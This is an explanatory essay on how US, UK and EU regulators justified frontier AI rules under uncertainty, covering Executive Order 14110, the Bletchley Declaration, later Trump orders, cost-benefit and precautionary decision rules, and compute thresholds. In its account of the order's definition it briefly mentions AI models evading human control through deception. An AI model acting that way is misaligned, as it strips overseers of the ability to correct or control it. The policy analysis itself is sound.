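# How governments justify AI safety regulation under uncertainty about capabilities and harms

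## What governments claimed and ordered between 2023 and 2026

AI safety regulation consists of the laws, orders and agreements that governments use to try to prevent serious harm from artificial intelligence. Most of the argument about it concerns frontier AI, meaning general-purpose models that match or exceed the most capable ones of their time, such as the large language models behind chatbots. Governments began paying serious attention to these models in 2023, within a year of ChatGPT's release. Nobody could then say with much confidence what the models could do, what the next ones would be able to do, or how much harm would result. Officials still had to decide whether to act.

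Accounts of this period usually start with two documents from the same week in autumn 2023. A US executive order created legal duties for companies and agencies, while a declaration that governments agreed to at a summit in England created none.

### Executive Order 14110

An executive order is a written instruction from the US president to federal agencies. It can draw only on powers the president already has under the Constitution or a statute, and a later president can revoke it with a signature. President Joe Biden signed *Executive Order 14110* (2023) on 30 October 2023. It runs to 36 pages in the Federal Register and covers immigration, patents, housing and health care as well as safety.

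Biden wrote little about the danger itself. He opened with AI's "extraordinary potential for both promise and peril" and then warned that irresponsible use could worsen fraud, discrimination, bias and disinformation, push people out of work, stifle competition and endanger national security. A few paragraphs later he named biotechnology, cybersecurity and critical infrastructure as pressing security risks. He wrote that AI systems "have reproduced and intensified existing inequities", but he described the catastrophic harms that now take up most of the debate as possibilities. On weapons, he wrote that AI "could" substantially increase the risk that someone misuses synthetic DNA, and he told agencies to evaluate "the potential for AI to be misused".

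The heaviest duties in the order fall on developers of a "dual-use foundation model". "Dual-use" is an export-control term for goods with both civilian and military uses, and a foundation model is a large model that developers can adapt to many tasks. A model has to meet all of these conditions:

- Its developer trained it on broad data, generally by self-supervision, which means that it learned from raw data without human labels.
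- It has at least tens of billions of parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets.
- It is applicable across a wide range of contexts.
- It shows high performance at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the national economy, or public health or safety, or someone could easily modify it to do so.

Biden gave three examples of such tasks: substantially lowering the barrier for non-experts who want chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; enabling powerful cyberattacks by finding and exploiting software flaws automatically; and evading human control through deception. A model that can do such tasks meets the definition even if its safeguards make it refuse dangerous requests.

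A developer can check a model's data, size and range of use in its own records. Whether the model performs well at dangerous tasks is a research question, and in October 2023 there was no agreed test for it. Biden told the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in the same order to start work on benchmarks. Without an agreed test, he used a compute threshold, an amount of training computation above which a model falls under a rule. He set it at 10²⁶ operations for most models until the Commerce Department defined something better.

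Biden's order required companies to report to the government, but they did not need permission to train or release a model. It relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law on industrial supply for national defence, and gave the Commerce Department 90 days to start requiring information from any company that was developing a model covered by the order or showed an intent to. The company had to describe its training activities and how it protected them from sophisticated attackers. It also had to report who owned and held the model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and how it guarded them. It had to share the results of red-team tests, in which testers deliberately look for flaws and dangerous behaviour. Anyone who acquired a very large computing cluster had to report its location and computing power. The order also told Commerce to propose rules requiring American cloud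 companies to report foreign customers who trained large models with possible uses in cyberattacks.

Biden also ordered a great deal of study:

- The Department of Homeland Security had 180 days to evaluate how people might misuse AI to make weapons of mass destruction, and to recommend whether and how to oversee the models concerned.
- The Department of Defense had 120 days to commission a biosecurity study from the National Academies, the country's main scientific advisory body.
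- The Department of Energy had 270 days to plan tools for testing models, including tools that could assess "near-term extrapolations" of what AI could do.
- Agencies responsible for critical infrastructure had 90 days to assess how AI might make it more vulnerable, and had to repeat the exercise every year.
- Commerce had 270 days to consult the public and report on models whose weights anyone can download, where Biden saw "substantial benefits to innovation, but also substantial security risks".

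Biden imposed the reporting duty before the main study of whether AI helps people make weapons was complete. Companies were to start reporting at 90 days, and the study was due at 180.

In the meantime, Biden only asserted the danger. The parts of the Federal Register text that deal with it cite earlier orders, statutes and other policy documents, such as NIST's AI Risk Management Framework and the White House's own Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, but no study, test result or particular incident. This is weak evidence that officials had no support for the claims, because presidents seldom footnote executive orders and officials may have had private briefings from companies or classified assessments. Still, a reader who doubted the danger could not check it from the text. Biden's description of the risks as "substantial" in the opening is also in some tension with the later pages, where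 he asked agencies to find out how large some of them were. The two are consistent if "substantial" meant "serious enough to look into", but less so if Biden was reporting a finding.

The reporting duties are easier to defend when seen as an evidence-seeking rule, one whose main purpose is to make information about risk available, because it is reasonable for a government to ask for information it lacks.

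### The Bletchley Declaration

The first AI Safety Summit opened at Bletchley Park on 1 November 2023, two days after Biden signed his executive order on AI. The countries present agreed the Bletchley Declaration that day, according to the UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023). The published text, the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), lists 28 countries and the European Union, including the United States and China. New Zealand joined a year later.

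The signatories went further than Biden had in describing the danger. They saw potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional" from the most significant capabilities of frontier models. They distinguished intentional misuse from problems of control, where a system does something its makers did not intend, and they were most worried about cybersecurity, biotechnology and disinformation. They said these problems arise partly because the capabilities "are not fully understood and are therefore hard to predict".

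Governments rarely admit such ignorance about a technology in writing. The signatories treated it as a reason to hurry, though a sceptic could treat it as a reason to wait. The work they called "especially urgent" was mainly research into the risks and how to address them. They gave no probability or date for a catastrophe and, like Biden, cited no study.

The Bletchley Declaration places no binding obligations on governments or companies. In it, governments "resolve" to cooperate and to support a scientific network, and they "encourage" companies to be open about how they measure and limit dangerous capabilities. Developers have "a particularly strong responsibility" for safety, but they answer to nobody if they neglect it. Countries should also consider a "pro-innovation and proportionate" approach, which may differ according to national circumstances. By contrast, a company that withheld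 a report required under Biden's order would have breached a legal obligation. The Declaration nevertheless uses stronger language about danger than the order does, probably because 29 parties with very different interests can agree on a warning far more easily than on a duty.

The European Union's AI Act, the main binding law outside the United States, entered into force in August 2024. It places stricter duties on riskier uses of AI and adds duties for providers of the most capable general-purpose models.

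### What officials did not know

"Uncertainty about AI" covers at least two kinds of ignorance, and they call for different evidence.

Capability uncertainty is not knowing what a model can do, or what the next one will be able to do. It exists because developers train a model and then find out what it has learned, rather than programming each ability in, and their tests can miss abilities the model has. The Bletchley signatories described this uncertainty when they wrote that capabilities are hard to predict.

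Harm uncertainty is not knowing how much damage a known capability would cause. Suppose testers establish beyond doubt that a model answers hard questions about viruses better than most biologists. More testing of the model still would not show whether a malicious person with no laboratory training could turn those answers into a weapon, because that also depends on materials, equipment, practical skill and the chance that somebody notices.

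Biden's definition of a dual-use foundation model combines capability and harm. It covers models with high performance at "tasks that pose a serious risk", so anyone who applies it has to judge both what the model can do and how dangerous the task is. A government can know a lot about one and almost nothing about the other. When a government claims that AI is dangerous, it helps to check which of the two its evidence addresses.

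In 1921 the economist Frank Knight made famous a distinction between risk, where the probabilities are known or measurable, and uncertainty, where they are not. A motor insurer does not know which customers will crash, but it has records of a great many drivers. If one customer in a hundred claims £5,000 in a year, the expected loss is 0.01 × £5,000, or £50 a customer, and the insurer can use that figure to set its price. A government has no such records when it asks how likely somebody is to use next year's AI model to start an epidemic. The event has never happened, the model does not exist yet, and researchers cannot survey the people who might attempt it. Some experts still estimate the probability, but they rely on judgement rather than records of past cases.

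Some AI harms are easier to measure. Auditors can count how often a hiring tool rejects equally qualified applicants from different groups, so discrimination is much closer to the kind of risk an insurer can calculate. Officials tend to use "risk" for all of these harms, however measurable they are. The Bletchley signatories promised "risk-based policies" in the same document in which they admitted that they could not predict AI capabilities, and it is not obvious how to grade risks whose probability and size are both unknown.

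### Five claims behind a rule

Evidence of danger, however good, does not by itself justify a regulation. A safety rule rests on five claims, which together make up its chain of justification:

1. The capability exists, or soon will.
2. The capability leads to harm.
3. The rule reduces the harm.
4. The cost of the rule is acceptable.
5. The government has the authority to impose it.

The justification fails if any one of the three claims is false, so confidence in one cannot replace confidence in the others. The doubts also compound. An official who is 80 per cent sure that the capability exists, 80 per cent sure that it would lead to harm if it did, and 80 per cent sure that the rule would then help is only about 51 per cent sure of all three (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8). The rule may still be justified, because a measure that imposes little burden can be worth having at much lower odds if the harm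 it addresses is very large.

Until NIST issued guidance on testing, section 4.2(a)(i)(C) of Biden's order required companies to report the results of "any red-team testing that the company has conducted" on certain dangers. One of these was that a model might make it easier for non-state actors to develop, acquire and use biological weapons.

Biden claimed very little about capability in this clause. It applies to "potential" dual-use foundation models, and he did not assert that any existing model could help a terrorist. The reports were supposed to help the government find out whether one could. He also presumed the step from capability to harm. The text does not explain how a model that performs well on such tests would lead to an actual attack, or how often that would happen.

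The claim that the rule reduces harm seems the weakest of the five, for a reason unrelated to AI science.

The clause covers tests that a company has conducted but does not require any. A developer that never tested for biological dangers would have had nothing to report. The clause also does not provide for any action after a worrying result. Reports could still have reduced harm indirectly if they led officials to use other powers or Congress to pass a law.

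The strongest argument for the clause is its light burden. Sending the government existing results is much less burdensome than a ban or a delay, even allowing for the danger of leaks. Biden gave no estimate of the burden, only a general assurance that his approach would address risks "without unduly reducing" AI's benefits. He relied on the Defense Production Act for authority. Whether that law, which concerns defence supply, covers safety reports from software companies is a legal question that evidence about AI cannot answer.

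The clause is defensible largely because it requires so little. The same limited evidence on capability and harm would be a much weaker justification for stopping a release.

### From revocation to the bills of December 2026

Donald Trump revoked Biden's AI order on 20 January 2025, the day he returned to office and less than fifteen months after Biden issued it. The revoking order, reprinted in the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025), lists the AI order among 78 measures. Trump's stated reasons concern diversity programmes, the border and climate policy, not AI.

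Three days later, Trump gave a reason specific to AI. In *Executive Order 14179* (Federal Register, 2025), he described existing AI policies as "barriers to American AI innovation" and made it national policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". He told officials to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order, suspend or rescind anything that obstructed this policy, and produce an action plan within 180 days. He named no project that the old rules had held up and gave no figure for their cost, so the case for deregulation had as little published evidence behind it as the case for regulation.

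In December 2025 Trump issued an order on federal preemption of state AI laws, meaning that federal policy would override them. On 2 June 2026 he signed *Executive Order 14409* (Federal Register, 2026), which set up a voluntary scheme for the government to examine frontier models before their wider release. *New Executive Order Signals Evolving Federal Approach to AI*, a briefing by the law firm Lathrop GPM, treats the June order as building on the December one. Cameron (2026), in *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance*, calls it a major shift from a laissez-faire approach. Trump had recently backed away from an earlier draft, which Cameron traces in part to Mythos, a model that its developer, Anthropic, had described as too dangerous to release to the public. A particular model had become part of the reason for a policy, whereas the reasons in 2023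 had concerned AI in general.

On 29 September 2026, Trump and leading technology companies agreed to a voluntary safety accord that includes independent audits, The Straits Times reported in *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). The six signatories have since promised to hire outside auditors by 31 December, according to Stan's *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (2026).

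Congress is considering three serious proposals for frontier AI: the SAFE AI Act (still a discussion draft), the MONITOR Act and the FRONTIER Act. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, report that each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, a power that Biden's reporting rules did not include. None had become law by early December 2026.

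## Decision rules for acting without known probabilities

Officials have to decide what to do about AI without a reliable estimate of the chance that it causes a catastrophe. Philosophers, lawyers and economists have proposed several rules for such decisions. The rules mostly lead to the same conclusions about cheap precautions against terrible dangers, but to different conclusions about expensive measures, such as delaying or banning a model.

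### Expected cost and benefit

Governments usually assess a regulation by comparing its expected costs with its expected benefits, where "expected" means weighted by probability. Suppose a rule costs C a year. Without it there is a probability p each year of a loss L, and the rule cuts that probability by a share e. The expected benefit is then p × e × L, so the rule pays for itself if

p > C / (eL)

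The right-hand side is the break-even probability. An official can calculate it without knowing p, and then only has to judge whether p is above or below it.

A hypothetical rule costs $2 billion a year and cuts the annual chance of a $10 trillion catastrophe by a tenth. Multiplying the proportional reduction in risk (e = 0.1) by the loss (L = $10 trillion) gives $1 trillion, and dividing the rule's cost by that amount gives a break-even probability of 0.002. The rule's expected benefit therefore exceeds its cost if the chance of catastrophe without the rule is above 0.2 per cent a year, or one in 500.

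The formula covers four of the five claims in the chain of justification. The values of p and L depend on whether the capability exists and leads to harm, e depends on whether the rule works, and C is the cost. The formula leaves out legal authority, so a rule can pass this test and still be unlawful.

Break-even analysis can sometimes show whether a rule is worth adopting even when regulators can't assign probabilities to its benefits. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2024), in *Knightian Uncertainty in the Regulatory Context*, imagines a cybersecurity rule that costs $100 million and has benefits somewhere between $150 million and $5 billion. Regulators should go ahead even if they have no idea where in that range the benefits fall, because even the lowest figure exceeds the cost.

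Catastrophic AI risk is harder to assess. Suppose that estimates of p range from 0.001 per cent to 1 per cent a year. At the low end, the $2 billion rule prevents an expected $10 million of damage a year, so it costs 200 times what it is worth. At the high end, it prevents $10 billion, five times its cost. The break-even probability of 0.2 per cent lies within this range, so the estimates don't settle whether the rule is justified. Uncertainty about e matters just as much. If the rule cuts the chance of catastrophe by a hundredth rather than a tenth, the break-even probability rises to 2 per cent, and the rule is not justified even at the highest estimate of p.

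Critics can object that this method requires a probability nobody knows. Some economists reply that people's choices imply one. Milton Friedman thought we may treat people as if they assigned a probability to every conceivable event. On this view, an official who adopts the $2 billion rule has shown that she puts p above one in 500. Sunstein answers that an observer could also work out probabilities from how his two Labradors respond to cars and strangers, but that doesn't mean the dogs know the odds. We can likewise infer a probability from the official's decision, but that probability isn't a reason for making it.

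Another rule is to treat every possibility as equally likely when there is no reason to favour any of them, but the result depends on how one lists the possibilities. Listing "catastrophe" and "no catastrophe" gives a 50 per cent chance of catastrophe. Splitting catastrophe into "engineered pandemic" and "loss of control" raises the chance to two-thirds without any new evidence.

A more modest defence of the method is that it­ shows what each side has to believe.

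An opponent of the $2 billion rule must argue that the annual chance of catastrophe is below one in 500, or dispute the size of the loss, the rule's effect or its cost.

High stakes can justify a lot of spending even at low probabilities. Shulman and Thornley, in *Longtermism's Limited Role*, argue that standard cost-benefit analysis implies that governments should spend much more on preventing catastrophes, without appealing to the interests of far-future generations. The Stanford economist Charles Jones (2025) estimated how much more they should spend on AI risk in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* American policymakers value a life at about $10 million, which implies that it is worth paying $100,000 per person to avoid a 1 per cent chance of death, more than the GDP per person of about $85,000.

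In his central case, Jones assumed a one-off 1 per cent risk of extinction at the end of a decade. He assumed that spending could remove at most half of this risk, and that spending a whole year's GDP would remove a quarter of it. Under these assumptions, the best policy was to spend 15.8 per cent of GDP every year on reducing the risk. He then ran 10 million simulations with different values, drawing the extinction risk evenly from between zero and 2 per cent. The best level of spending averaged 8.1 per cent of GDP, but it was zero in 33.1 per cent of the runs.

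Those zeros come from runs in which the risk is small and spending does little to reduce it. By Jones's approximation, with everything else at its central value, spending stops being worthwhile once the ten-year risk falls below about a third of a per cent. This is another break-even probability, and people who disagree about AI disagree about whether the risk is above or below it. The 8.1 per cent average also depends on the range of risks Jones chose to draw from. It is a good reason to doubt that the right amount of spending is obviously zero, but it does not establish what the right amount is.

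### How much risk growth is worth

People would still disagree about what to do if they knew the probability of harm, because they differ over how much danger they would accept for greater wealth. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) imagined an AI that raises economic growth to 10 per cent a year but carries some chance of human extinction for each year of use. In his model, society should keep using it until the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption, equals the growth rate divided by the annual risk. In the United States a year of life is worth about $250,000, or six times average consumption. The ratio of growth to risk is 10 if the annual risk is 1 per cent, which is high enough to justify starting to use the AI, but it falls to 5 if the risk is 2 per cent, which is too low.

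How long to continue depends on how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer. Economists express this with a coefficient of risk aversion, and a higher coefficient means the value falls faster.

| Annual extinction risk | Risk aversion | Years of use | Rise in consumption | Total extinction risk accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 | 40 | 55-fold | 33% |
| 1% | 2 | 4.5 | 57% | 4% |
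| 1% | 3 | 2.4 | 27% | 2% |
| 2% | 1, 2 or 3 | 0 | None | 0% |

Jones calls the two annual risks "completely made up". The results are still informative, because the period of use falls from forty years to none when the annual risk rises from 1 to 2 per cent, a difference nobody could reliably detect.

The acceptable risk is also higher if AI lengthens lives. In a second version of the model, where society takes the whole extinction risk at once, people with a coefficient of 2 should accept at most a 4.9 per cent risk in return for 10 per cent growth. If AI also raised life expectancy from 100 to 200 years, they should accept up to 29 per cent, because years of life gained directly offset years of life risked, while extra wealth matters less and less to people who are already rich.

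Jones left out the option of waiting until AI is safer. Houlden's *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk': An Extension* adds that option. After correcting an error in the code in August 2025, Houlden found that pausing is best under some assumptions.

### The precautionary principle

Under the weak form of the precautionary principle, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to delay action against serious harm. Governments adopted a version of it for the environment at the 1992 Earth Summit in Rio de Janeiro, and it is a doctrine in some legal systems. The Bletchley signatories reasoned in much the same way when they cited their poor understanding of AI as grounds for urgency.

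The weak principle is hard to disagree with, but it doesn't specify how much evidence is enough or how much to spend. An official who follows the break-even formula doesn't wait for certainty either. She would adopt the $2 billion rule even if she put the probability of a catastrophe that year at only 0.3 per cent. The principle is still useful for rebutting the common argument that governments shouldn't act because nobody has proved the danger yet.

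The strong form of the precautionary principle requires developers to show that an activity is safe before it goes ahead. An open letter of March 2023 came close to this position for AI. Its signatories called for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. Laboratories and outside experts would use the pause to write protocols ensuring that systems were "safe beyond a reasonable doubt".

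Sunstein, in *The Paralyzing Principle*, objects to strong precaution because there are risks on all sides, and anyone who tries to guard against all of them will end up "forbidding every imaginable step, including no step at all". For example, a model that can help design a virus may also help design a vaccine. If regulators hold it back until its developer proves that it will never help a terrorist, a natural epidemic may kill people whom the vaccine would have saved. Regulators have no proof that the delay is safe, so strong precaution, applied consistently, would forbid the delay too.

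Defenders can reply that the risks on the two sides are not equally bad. A year's delay in medical research may lead to many deaths, but the survivors can resume the work, whereas extinction is permanent. This is a good reply, but it requires replacing the general principle with a narrower one about catastrophes.

### Maximin

Maximin is the most developed version of that narrower principle. An official who follows it chooses the option whose worst outcome is least bad. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner, whom Sunstein discusses at length, illustrates it with two options. The first brings either $100 or a bullet, and the second brings either $50 or a slap on the wrist. If you know nothing about the odds, it seems wise to choose the second.

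Gardiner took his conditions for using the rule from John Rawls, who used maximin in his theory of justice. The rule applies when nobody can assign reliable probabilities, the decision-maker cares little about gains beyond what the safe option guarantees, and the risky option could lead to an outcome the decision-maker could hardly accept. Gardiner adds that the threat must be realistic, because otherwise anyone could use the rule to stop any technology by imagining a sufficiently horrible result.

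Economists have long objected that only an infinitely risk-averse person would follow maximin, the rule of choosing the option with the best worst case, because it could mean giving up a near-certain fortune to avoid a one-in-a-million disaster. Sunstein thinks this objection is misplaced because it assumes the probabilities are known, and maximin is meant for people who don't know them.

He takes the cost of the rule much more seriously. Suppose that allowing a new technology could bring anything from a gain of $2 billion a year to a loss of $10 million. An official who followed maximin would ban it, because the worst result of a ban is zero. The ban would give up a possible $2 billion a year to avoid a loss that a rich country would barely notice. A government also can't follow the rule for every danger at once. If it faces a thousand possible catastrophes of unknown probability and pays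 heavily to eliminate a few of them, it may have nothing left for the ordinary disasters that it knows are likely.

For these reasons, Sunstein (2020), in *Maximin*, calls the rule "a terrible idea" for regulation in general, though he finds it attractive in some circumstances. He later defends it only where one option's worst outcome is far worse than the other's, the possible gains are not hugely different, and avoiding the worst outcome does not mean an extremely large loss. When a genuine catastrophe has an unknown probability and it would be imprudent to wait and learn, he thinks strong protective measures are reasonable, and he accepts that this may mean taking too many precautions.

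A government can reasonably take that attitude only when the precautions impose a fairly light burden. Biden's reporting duty therefore fits the conditions well, but a ban on advanced AI does not. Sunstein himself expects that eliminating the worst cases would sacrifice "extraordinary gains in terms of money, health, safety and more", and a government could not claim to care little about those. The worst outcome of a ban may also be dreadful, if AI would have stopped a pandemic that kills hundreds of millions of people. If both a ban and its absence could lead to catastrophe, officials have to judge which catastrophe is more likely, and for that they need the probabilities they hoped to do without.

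Sunstein also thinks that total ignorance is rare. Regulators can often at least put a risk within a range, such as 1 to 5 per cent. Break-even analysis can then settle some cases, and maximin is left for the few where regulators cannot estimate even a rough range.

### The value of waiting

All of these rules treat the decision as one that officials make once, but officials can often wait and learn more. Option value is what a government gains by waiting to learn more before taking a step it cannot undo.

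Suppose that a model would bring a benefit B in each of two periods. There is a probability q that it is dangerous, in which case deploying it causes an irreversible harm H. The government can deploy it now, or wait one period, learn the truth and deploy only if the model is safe. The expected values are:

- deploy now: 2B − qH
- wait: (1 − q)B

Suppose B is 1 and H is 21. Deploying now is worth 2 − 21q, which is positive as long as q is below about 9.5 per cent. Waiting is worth 1 − q, which is better once q exceeds 5 per cent. If q is 7 per cent, deploying now is worth 0.53 and waiting is worth 0.93. An official who only compared deploying now with never deploying would approve the model. That would be a mistake, because waiting gives up one period's benefit but avoids the harm entirely.

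This depends on two assumptions. The first is that the truth will emerge even if the model is not deployed. If it can be learned only through deployment, the official knows no more after waiting a period than she did before, so she should either deploy at once or not at all. At 7 per cent, deploying in the second period would be worth 1 − 1.47 = −0.47, so an official who waited would never deploy and would get nothing instead of the 0.53 from deploying at once.

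The other assumption is that nobody can undo the deployment. Suppose instead that the government can withdraw a dangerous model after one period, when it has brought a benefit of 1 and done only 1 in harm, which cancel out. A safe model still brings 2, so deploying now is worth 2(1 − q), twice the value of waiting, however high q is. In practice, a company can withdraw a model that runs on its own servers, but it cannot recall model weights that people have downloaded.

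Opponents of regulation can also appeal to option value. For two decades, official guidance to American agencies suggested that they consider deferring a rule while they gathered data, though it warned that delay has drawbacks too. Whether the rule or the deployment should wait depends on which is harder to reverse. Trump revoked Biden's order with a signature, which suggests that rules are often easier to take back than published model weights. But a rule that drove an industry abroad might do damage that lasted after its repeal.

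### Models of gradual adoption

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, extended this reasoning to a whole economy. Each sector can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster but may turn out to have disastrous uses. If a disaster occurs, some sectors cannot switch back, and the damage increases with the technology's capability. Society learns just from the passage of time, because each year without a disaster lowers the estimated chance that one is coming. A sector should switch once its immediate gain exceeds the expected loss, which is the product of the chance of a disaster, the chance of being unable to switch back, and the resulting damage.

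The best policy is to adopt the technology slowly at first and speed up later, starting with the sectors where it could do least harm. Acemoglu and Lensman's example assumes a 20 per cent initial chance that a disaster is coming, and an average wait of 20 years if it is. The chance falls to about 8 per cent after 20 years without a disaster and about 3 per cent after 40. The example also assumes that a disaster would cost each affected sector between one and five times its output, and that half of the sectors using the technology could not switch back. Full adoption then takes about 40 years if the new technology grows 0.6 percentage points a year faster than the old one.

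If the technology grows 1.8 points faster, adoption should take almost 60 years. Faster growth justifies a longer delay because the danger also grows faster, and because so much of the benefit lies in the distant future that a short delay sacrifices relatively little of it. In sectors where the damage would be small compared with output, faster growth is instead a reason to adopt sooner.

In this model, private companies adopt AI too quickly because they bear only part of the damage, and they may also adopt it in the wrong order. For example, a social media platform could profit from AI-generated disinformation that is disastrous for democracy. Acemoglu and Lensman show that a tax tailored to each sector would correct this, and that banning AI in the most dangerous sectors until the risk has fallen would be better than doing nothing. They admit to "a huge amount of uncertainty" about the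 numbers, so the 40- and 60-year figures illustrate the mechanism and don't predict an actual timetable.

*How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans, 2024) challenges the assumption that society learns about harms just by waiting. In the paper's two-period model, society may find out about harm only by using AI. The more widely people use it in the first period, the more likely they are to discover that it is harmful.

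Suppose that AI brings a benefit of 1 in each period and, if it is harmful, also does damage of 10. A government that ignored learning would adopt it only if the probability of harm, q, were below 10 per cent. Suppose instead that the government can adopt it fully, observe the results and withdraw it if it proves harmful. The first period is worth 1 − 10q on average. If no harm appears, which has probability 1 − q, the second period is worth another 1, or 0.9 after a discount for the delay. The total is positive for any q below about 17 per cent. When q is between 10 and about 17 per cent, the government should therefore accept an expected loss in the first period because of what it will learn.

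Gans compares four situations. In the table, an optimist is a government that would adopt AI based on its current beliefs, and a pessimist is one that would not.

| How society learns about harm | Adoption is reversible | Adoption is irreversible |
|---|---|---|
| Only by using AI | Learning is a reason to adopt faster | Optimists should slow down; pessimists may have reason to try some AI |
| In the laboratory, or by waiting | Learning makes no difference to the pace | Optimists should slow down; pessimists should not change course |

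The case for delay is therefore strongest when testing can reveal the danger and nobody can reverse the release. Gans is mainly concerned with a different kind of harm, which is hard to assess before people use the technology. *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, Economic Policy's summary of his argument, mentions misinformation, disruption to education and the replacement of workers. He is probably right about those. A school system that tries an AI tutor and finds that pupils learn less can usually drop it. But deployment would reveal that a model helps people start epidemics only after somebody had started one, and that is far too much harm to accept for the information. A government that treats both kinds of harm alike will either delay AI tutors too long or allow the release of models with virology knowledge too soon.

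### When the company knows more than the regulator

In the models of Acemoglu and Lensman and of Gans, a single planner sees all the available evidence. In practice, a company usually knows much more about its own model than officials do, and it has reasons not to disclose what it knows. In *Robust Technology Regulation*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2024) asked what a regulator should do if she cannot tell whether a developer will learn anything, what it will learn, or how quickly.

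Koh and Sanguanmoo assume that a technology is either beneficial or harmful, that the developer learns which only by developing it further, and that nobody can undo the research. They also assume that the developer always wants to go at least as far as the regulator would on the same evidence, for example because other people would suffer much of the harm. They then apply maximin to what the developer might learn, looking for the policy that gives the regulator the best result under the worst possible pattern of learning.

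Koh and Sanguanmoo's answer is a fixed entry fee and a hard cap on development, with no further tax below the cap. Because the fee does not grow with development, it does not distort the developer's decision about when to stop. If bad news persuades an eager developer to stop early, the more cautious regulator would want that too. The cap guards against "weak optimism", in which each step without a disaster makes the developer just confident enough to continue, although the regulator would stop if she held the same belief. They show that without a cap, the regulator's possible losses are unlimited in some plausible cases.

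The drawback of a hard cap is that it also stops a developer with excellent evidence of safety, because the regulator cannot distinguish strong optimism from weak. Koh and Sanguanmoo propose that the regulator also learn, and raise or lower the cap as her own evidence changes. This works only if the government has enough expertise to gather and judge evidence independently of the companies.

This policy's cap still depends on a probability, the regulator and developer's shared initial estimate of the chance that the technology is beneficial. The policy protects a regulator that doesn't know what the company will discover, but it does not correct an error in that initial estimate.

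She would also need a way to measure how far development has gone. For AI, Koh and Sanguanmoo suggest the number of operations used to train a model. Biden had used the same measure for his reporting threshold.

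## Training compute as a stand-in for dangerous capability

Ideally an AI safety law would apply to models with dangerous capabilities. But those capabilities emerge only after training, which is too late for some precautions, such as protecting the training run from thieves. Legislators have therefore mostly used training compute, the number of operations that training takes, as a substitute.

### Why regulators count operations

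*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) lists the practical advantages of using training compute as a threshold. A large training run costs millions of dollars, so a company plans it carefully and knows before it begins roughly how many operations it will take. Working out the figure costs almost nothing, and a cloud provider can check it from its records of chip use, without seeing the model's design or data. The cost of a run also rises with compute. Heim and Koessler roughly estimate that renting the chips costs about $70 million for a run of 10²⁶ operations and about $7 million for one of 10²⁵, so a threshold at either level spares universities and most start-ups.

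The evidence linking training compute to danger starts with scaling laws, which are statistical relationships between the resources used to train a model and how well it performs. In the best-known early study, from 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues found that a language model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text, falls smoothly as compute increases. Increasing compute tenfold cut the loss by about 11 per cent.

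Heim and Koessler link training compute to risk only indirectly, in three steps: compute correlates with loss, loss with capabilities, and capabilities with risk. Scaling studies have mostly measured the first step. The second is less regular, because some abilities seem to jump while loss falls gradually, and larger models have done worse on a few tasks. Risk also depends on much besides the model, including how many people want to misuse it and how well society can defend itself. Even though Heim and Koessler defend the use of compute, they call it a "very crude proxy" for risk.

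A compute threshold therefore offers indirect evidence that a dangerous capability exists, and almost none that the capability leads to harm.

### The official figures

Biden's 2023 order contained two interim thresholds besides the general one of 10²⁶ operations. In the Federal Register text they are:

- more than 10²³ operations for a model trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as the sequences of DNA or proteins;
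- for a computing cluster, a theoretical maximum of 10²⁰ operations per second for training AI, with the machines in a single data centre and network links of over 100 gigabits per second.

The cluster figure is a speed, while the other two are total numbers of operations. A cluster exactly at the threshold, running at its theoretical maximum, would perform 10²⁶ operations in about eleven and a half days and would pass the biological threshold in under 17 minutes.

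Biden gave no reason for any of these numbers. The biological figure is a thousand times lower than the general one, presumably because officials worried that a small specialised model could be dangerous in that field.

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations. The provider must then notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. The provider can argue that its model is an exception. The law firm Fenwick's *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute* notes that the Commission can also classify a model on other grounds, including benchmarks, so a model below the threshold is not automatically exempt.

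*On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (Hooker, 2024) examined the policies that used these thresholds and found that none of them justified choosing 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ operations over another number. It also noted that no model in use at the time met the American threshold and that only a handful would meet the European one. This suggests that officials may have based the thresholds on the size of existing models, setting the American one just above the largest and the European one low enough to include the largest few. That is a sensible way to decide which companies to watch, but it only ranks models by size, and nobody had found that danger begins at either threshold.

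### How large a model reaches the threshold

Developers can estimate training compute with a simple formula:

C ≈ 6ND

C is the number of operations, N is the number of parameters, and D is the number of tokens (words or parts of words) in the training data. For each token, the computer performs about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameter.

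A model with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of training data needs about

6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations.

This is a little under two-thirds of the European threshold and about 6 per cent of the American one. Training the same model on 24 trillion tokens would cross the European threshold. A model with a trillion parameters would need about 17 trillion tokens to reach the American threshold of 10²⁶.

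The trillion-parameter example assumes a "dense" model, which uses all its parameters for every token. Many developers now build models that use only some of their parameters for each token. If the model in the example used an eighth of them, N would be 125 billion, and training it on 17 trillion tokens would take about 1.3 × 10²⁵ operations. Two models with the same total number of parameters can therefore be on opposite sides of the American threshold.

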